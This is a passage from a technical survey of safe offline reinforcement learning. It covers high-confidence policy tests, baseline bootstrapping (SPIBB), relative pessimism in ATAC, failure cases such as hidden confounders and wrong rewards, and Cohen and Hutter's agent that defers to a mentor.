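The chance of accepting a bad policy grows with repeated testing. The 2015 paper originally put the upper limit on this chance at $2\delta$ over $k$ updates, which Thomas (2017) corrected to $k\delta$ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*. With a 5% error probability per test, the limit after ten updates is therefore 50%. A developer could bring the overall limit back to 5% by allowing each test an error probability of only 0.5%, but by Hoeffding's inequality each test would then need 77% more data. According to the driving paper, successive updates should improve performance steadily,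 but a series of tests at a fixed error probability can't guarantee this.

The test also favours policies that resemble the behaviour policy. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), which proposes the method for updating marketing policies at fixed intervals, found that a policy's value was easier to estimate when it was closer to the random policy that produced the data. A much better policy may fail the test simply because few customers received the offers it would make.

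Choosing a policy without trials is much easier when old records show what any policy would have achieved. *InvEvolve* (2026) uses a language model to write rules for ordering stock. In each round, it replays the candidate rules on the decision-maker's past data and uses confidence intervals to help choose one. If a shop has recorded all past demand, and demand did not depend on how much stock it held, it can calculate what any ordering rule would have earned. A hospital can't do the same, because its records don't show how a patient would have responded to a different drug.

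### Keeping the baseline's action where data are scarce

A learner can also limit the risk while it builds the policy. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, introduced a method called SPIBB, which changes the baseline only where there are enough records:

1. **Count.** It counts the records for every combination of state and action.
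2. **Copy.** If a combination has fewer records than a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy takes that action exactly as often as the baseline does.
3. **Improve.** In each state, it gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough records.

Suppose doctors give drug A to 50% of patients in some state, B to 30% and C to 20%, and only C has too few records. If B has a higher estimate than A, the new policy gives B to 80% of patients and C to 20%. A count-based penalty would usually make the learner drop C. SPIBB keeps it because the doctors may have had good reasons to use it. A variant of SPIBB lets the policy give C less often than the doctors do, but never more often.

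Their Theorem 2 states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the new policy is worse than the baseline by at most

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \hat G$$

where $V_{max}$ is the largest possible value, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\hat G$ is the estimated improvement over the baseline. The variant has no such guarantee.

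This guarantee requires a very large amount of data. In a problem with 100 states, four actions, a largest value of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the threshold must be about 100 million records per combination of state and action to limit the loss to 0.1 with 90% probability, without counting on any estimated improvement. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, reduced the threshold by treating each move to one of many possible next states as a chain of two-way choices. The required count then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of the number itself. The chain appears only in the proof, so the algorithm stays the same. The example still needs more than 10 million records per combination, which Wienhöft and colleagues call infeasible. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) removes the dependence on the number of states and actions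 by directly restricting which combinations the new policy may use.

In practice, researchers choose the threshold by hand, so it is another setting that controls how cautious the policy is. Laroche and colleagues used a threshold of 20 in one experiment on a grid of 25 squares. At a 5% failure probability, the theorem limits the loss in that experiment to 128 minus the estimated improvement, although no policy can be worth more than 1. The evidence that SPIBB works at such thresholds therefore comes from experiments, not from the theorem.

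Those experiments repeated the training on 100,000 random datasets and recorded the average result and the average of the worst 1%. The naive learner beat the baseline on average, but it sometimes learned a terrible policy, even from large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice. A learner with a count-based penalty did very well on average with a coefficient of 0.003. At 0.002 or less it behaved like the naive learner, and at 0.004 or more it stayed in the middle of the grid instead of going to the goal. Even at 0.003, the worst 1% of its policies from small datasets were worse than the baseline, while those from the SPIBB variant were not.

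The benefit depends on how good the baseline is. In random environments with a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. With a poor baseline, the naive and penalised learners did better than SPIBB on small datasets, because almost any change was an improvement and SPIBB made too few changes.

The worst 1% here are policies learned from unlucky datasets, each judged by its average performance. A policy with a good average can still kill one patient in 100, whichever dataset it came from, so these results are evidence of safe improvement but don't show that a policy avoids catastrophes.

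### Relative pessimism

Counting is impractical when many measurements describe each state. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) instead compares each policy with the behaviour policy under the least favourable value function that fits the data. The paper calls this *relative pessimism* and names its algorithm ATAC. *Absolute pessimism* lowers each policy's estimated value without comparing it with the behaviour policy's.

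ATAC is a game between a policy, called the *actor*, and a value function, called the *critic*. For a policy $\pi$ and a value function $f$, let

$$L(\pi,f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\big], \qquad B(\pi,f) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(s,a) - T^\pi f(s,a))^2\big]$$

The averages are over the states and actions in the data, and $f(s,\pi)$ is the average value of the actions that $\pi$ takes in state $s$. $L$ is the advantage of $\pi$ over the recorded actions, according to $f$. $B$ is the Bellman error, where $T^\pi f$ is the expected reward plus the discounted value of following $\pi$ from the next state. The critic and the actor then solve

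$$f^\pi \in \arg\min_f\; L(\pi,f) + \beta B(\pi,f), \qquad \hat\pi \in \arg\max_\pi\; L(\pi,f^\pi)$$

The critic is trained to score the policy below the behaviour policy while keeping the Bellman error small. The actor is trained to find the policy that scores highest when the critic evaluates it this way. A larger $\beta$ makes the critic fit the data more closely, so it reduces pessimism here, whereas larger coefficients in earlier sections increased it.

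#### Why the result is no worse than the behaviour policy

With unlimited data, the solution is at least as good as the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ for every $\beta \ge 0$.

First, let $Q^\pi$ be the true value function of $\pi$. A standard result called the performance difference lemma gives

$$(1-\gamma)\,(v^\pi - v^{\pi_b}) = L(\pi, Q^\pi)$$

Next, $Q^\pi$ has no Bellman error, and the critic could have chosen it. The critic's minimum is therefore no higher than $L(\pi,Q^\pi)$. Since $\beta B$ is never negative,

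$$L(\pi,f^\pi) \;\le\; L(\pi,f^\pi) + \beta B(\pi,f^\pi) \;\le\; L(\pi,Q^\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,(v^\pi - v^{\pi_b})$$

So the actor's score never overstates a policy's true advantage.

The behaviour policy always scores zero, because its average advantage over itself is zero under any value function. The actor picks the policy with the highest score, so the chosen policy scores at least zero. Its true advantage is at least as large as its score, so that is also at least zero.

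*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) applied the same idea to sets of possible environments. Its method chooses the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the baseline. That improvement is never negative, because the baseline is one of the policies it can choose.

Absolute pessimism lacks this property because it can underrate the behaviour policy. Suppose a hospital's current treatment has a true survival rate of 60%, 60% of the 50 patients who received it survived, and an alternative is known to save 45%. With a 5% failure probability, Hoeffding's margin for the current treatment is 0.17, so its lower bound is 0.43. An absolute pessimist switches to the alternative, and 15 more patients in every 100 die. With half the margin, it would have kept the current treatment. A relative pessimist keeps it with either margin, because the current treatment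 scores zero against itself and the alternative scores below zero.

At $\beta = 0$, ATAC ignores the rewards and imitates the behaviour policy. An algorithm that used absolute pessimism and ignored the Bellman error would learn nothing, because its critic could give every policy the lowest possible value.

#### Assumptions and finite data

The proof requires four things:

- The critic can represent the true value function of every policy that the actor might choose.
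- The actor can represent the behaviour policy.
- The data are unlimited and come from the states that the behaviour policy visits.
- The actor finds the best solution to the game.

With $N$ records, Cheng and colleagues show that with high probability the learned policy falls short of the behaviour policy by at most

$$c\left(\frac{V_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} + \frac{\beta V_{max}^2\, d}{(1-\gamma)N}\right) + \varepsilon_{opt}$$

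where $c$ is a constant, $d$ measures the complexity of the policies and value functions, and $\varepsilon_{opt}$ is the loss from imperfect optimisation. The coefficient now matters, but the statistical error still vanishes as data accumulate if $\beta$ grows more slowly than $N$.

This limit can be very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99, a complexity of 100 and a million records, the first term is 100 times the constant, and 100 is also the highest value any policy can have. Reducing the term to 1 times the constant would take ten billion records.

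The best guarantee of improvement still requires a suitable $\beta$. Cheng and colleagues prove that if $\beta$ grows in proportion to $N^{2/3}$, ATAC can compete with the best policy that the data cover well, with a statistical error that shrinks as $N^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. This result also assumes that the value functions are Bellman complete, an assumption that the guarantee against the behaviour policy does not need.

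In experiments with the D4RL hopping robot, ATAC beat the behaviour policy for almost every $\beta$ except very large ones. On one dataset it did so for $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, while a version with absolute pessimism worked only in a narrow range. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting at $\beta = 0$ and raising it through trials until performance drops, so that no trial uses a policy much worse than the existing one. This makes online tuning safer but still requires it. They chose $\beta$ for their own benchmark scores through such trials.

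ATAC failed to match the behaviour policy on data from human demonstrations. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, the recorded human behaviour scored 207.8 and ATAC scored 53.1. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the demonstrators' actions depended on more than the current state, so no policy available to the actor could reproduce them. Policies learned from doctors' decisions may have the same problem, because doctors also rely on more than the recorded state.

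ARMOR, a model-based successor to ATAC, aims to improve on any chosen baseline policy, not only the one that produced the data. The computational problem remains. Cheng and colleagues know of no actor that provably solves its part of the game efficiently, except when the value functions are linear and the policies belong to a simple class.

### What no penalty covers

These guarantees apply to the environment, states and rewards in the data. If the data misrepresent the situation in which people will use the policy, it can do harm even when all the guarantees hold.

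The environment may have changed since the data were collected. If bacteria have become resistant to an antibiotic since then, more old hospital records only make the learner more confident in an outdated success rate. Some methods prepare for the worst environment within a set distance of the recorded one, but someone has to choose that distance. Wienhöft and colleagues mention extensions of safe policy improvement to changing environments and to partly observed ones.

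Hidden confounders can mislead even a very cautious learner. Suppose half of patients are severely ill, but the records don't show which half. A drug raises survival from 30% to 40% among the severely ill and makes no difference to the others, 90% of whom survive. Doctors can see who is severely ill, and they give the drug to 90% of those patients and 10% of the others. In the records, 45% of treated patients survive and 84% of untreated ones do.

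With enough records, any of the methods above that uses these figures will select a policy of giving nobody the drug. The estimated survival rate without the drug is 84%, against 64.5% under the doctors, so the new policy easily passes a high-confidence test. Both options have plenty of records, so SPIBB also permits the change. But only 60% of patients actually survive under the new policy, fewer than under the doctors.

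The reward may also be wrong, and an uncertainty penalty doesn't correct for this because it only accounts for error in estimating the chosen reward. If the reward counts blood pressure but not kidney damage, a policy can have a high lower bound on total reward and still damage the kidneys.

Finally, the behaviour policy may have been dangerous. A guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline gives patients little protection if the baseline often harms them. SPIBB copies the baseline's rare actions, including any rare mistakes, and a proximal penalty discourages departures from the baseline's harmful actions as well as its good ones.

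### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can make up for a wrong reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies on simulated robot tasks, and for many of them replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. On many datasets, the policies trained on these false rewards performed well, and some beat policies trained on the true reward.

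One task is to make a one-legged robot hop forward without falling. With negated rewards, an online learner would have an incentive to fall early, because a fall ends the episode and stops the losses. Pessimism removes that incentive for an offline learner if falling takes it outside the data, where it assigns a very low value. In most of these datasets, longer episodes also had higher returns, so a policy that stayed upright tended to do well. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a *survival instinct*.

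Pessimism differs from imitation because it takes the long term into account. In a grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid, recording stopped whenever the agent touched the lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A learner that copied the recorded moves failed. Pessimistic value iteration reached the key under all three false rewards because it gave a low value to any path whose records ended early.

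Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises the reward it is given, subject to staying within the data. If every policy that does this is also nearly optimal under the true reward, a condition they call *positive data bias*, the learner will do well even when the reward it is given is false. Their theorem also requires the data to cover the best policy.

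The condition often fails. In the HalfCheetah datasets, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so survival doesn't show how well a policy performed, and policies trained on false rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Records from many different policies also weakened the effect, because a learner could stay within the data in many ways, some of them bad. Broad coverage can therefore hurt a learner with a wrong reward, although it helps one with the right reward.

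The hopping result also depended on how the researchers prepared the data. When they trained with false rewards, they removed the final transition of each fall, so that falling led outside the data. A hospital record ends when a patient dies, but also when a patient recovers and goes home. If developers treated both as the end of the data, the learner might favour long stays over recovery. To prevent this, they would have to mark discharge as a lasting good state, like the key in the grid.

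Developers can deliberately bias the data in a useful way. On a benchmark for safe learning, Li and colleagues deleted every transition marked as unsafe and then trained ordinary pessimistic methods. These performed about as well as the best specialised method for each task, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle. This approach requires someone to recognise and label the unsafe transitions, and a safe policy that can stay within the remaining data.

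The same pull can preserve harmful patterns. Li and colleagues warn that the learner may reproduce social biases in its data, and that changing the reward labels may not correct them. If the bias in the data conflicts with what the user wants, even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour.

### Deferring to a mentor

People cannot label unsafe outcomes that nobody has foreseen. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an idealised agent that probably avoids causing disasters its designers cannot define. The agent learns while acting and can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a human expert, so its setting is not strictly offline.

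The agent assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It takes the most probable models until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total probability, then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. It also samples plausible models of the world and the mentor, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If that estimate exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's policy by a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the agent lets the mentor choose.

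Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. A pessimistic agent can still improve on the mentor. If the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

Their safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened before. The probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

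$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w}$$

where $w$ is the initial probability of the true model. The constant $c_E$ compares this with the initial probability of a "disaster model", which matches the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as $E$ has not happened, no observation can favour one model over the other. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent therefore keeps the disaster model in its set, where causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. It takes another action or asks the mentor.

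The required pessimism can be extreme. If the true model starts with a probability of 1% and the disaster model is 1,000 times less likely, a 95% guarantee needs a $\beta$ of 0.9999995. Letting the mentor act for a while first would raise the true model's probability and make the requirement easier to meet.

The agent's set of models must include the true environment, and the event must be simple enough for those models to detect. Computing the agent's decisions is impractical except with very simple models. The performance results also don't limit how long the agent may take to match its mentor, because a general environment can contain traps from which nobody can recover.

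The mentor can still cause the event, so the theorem guarantees safety from a disaster only if the mentor would not cause it. The guarantee also doesn't cover a kind of disaster that has already happened, because the agent would have ruled out the disaster model when the zero rewards it predicted never came.
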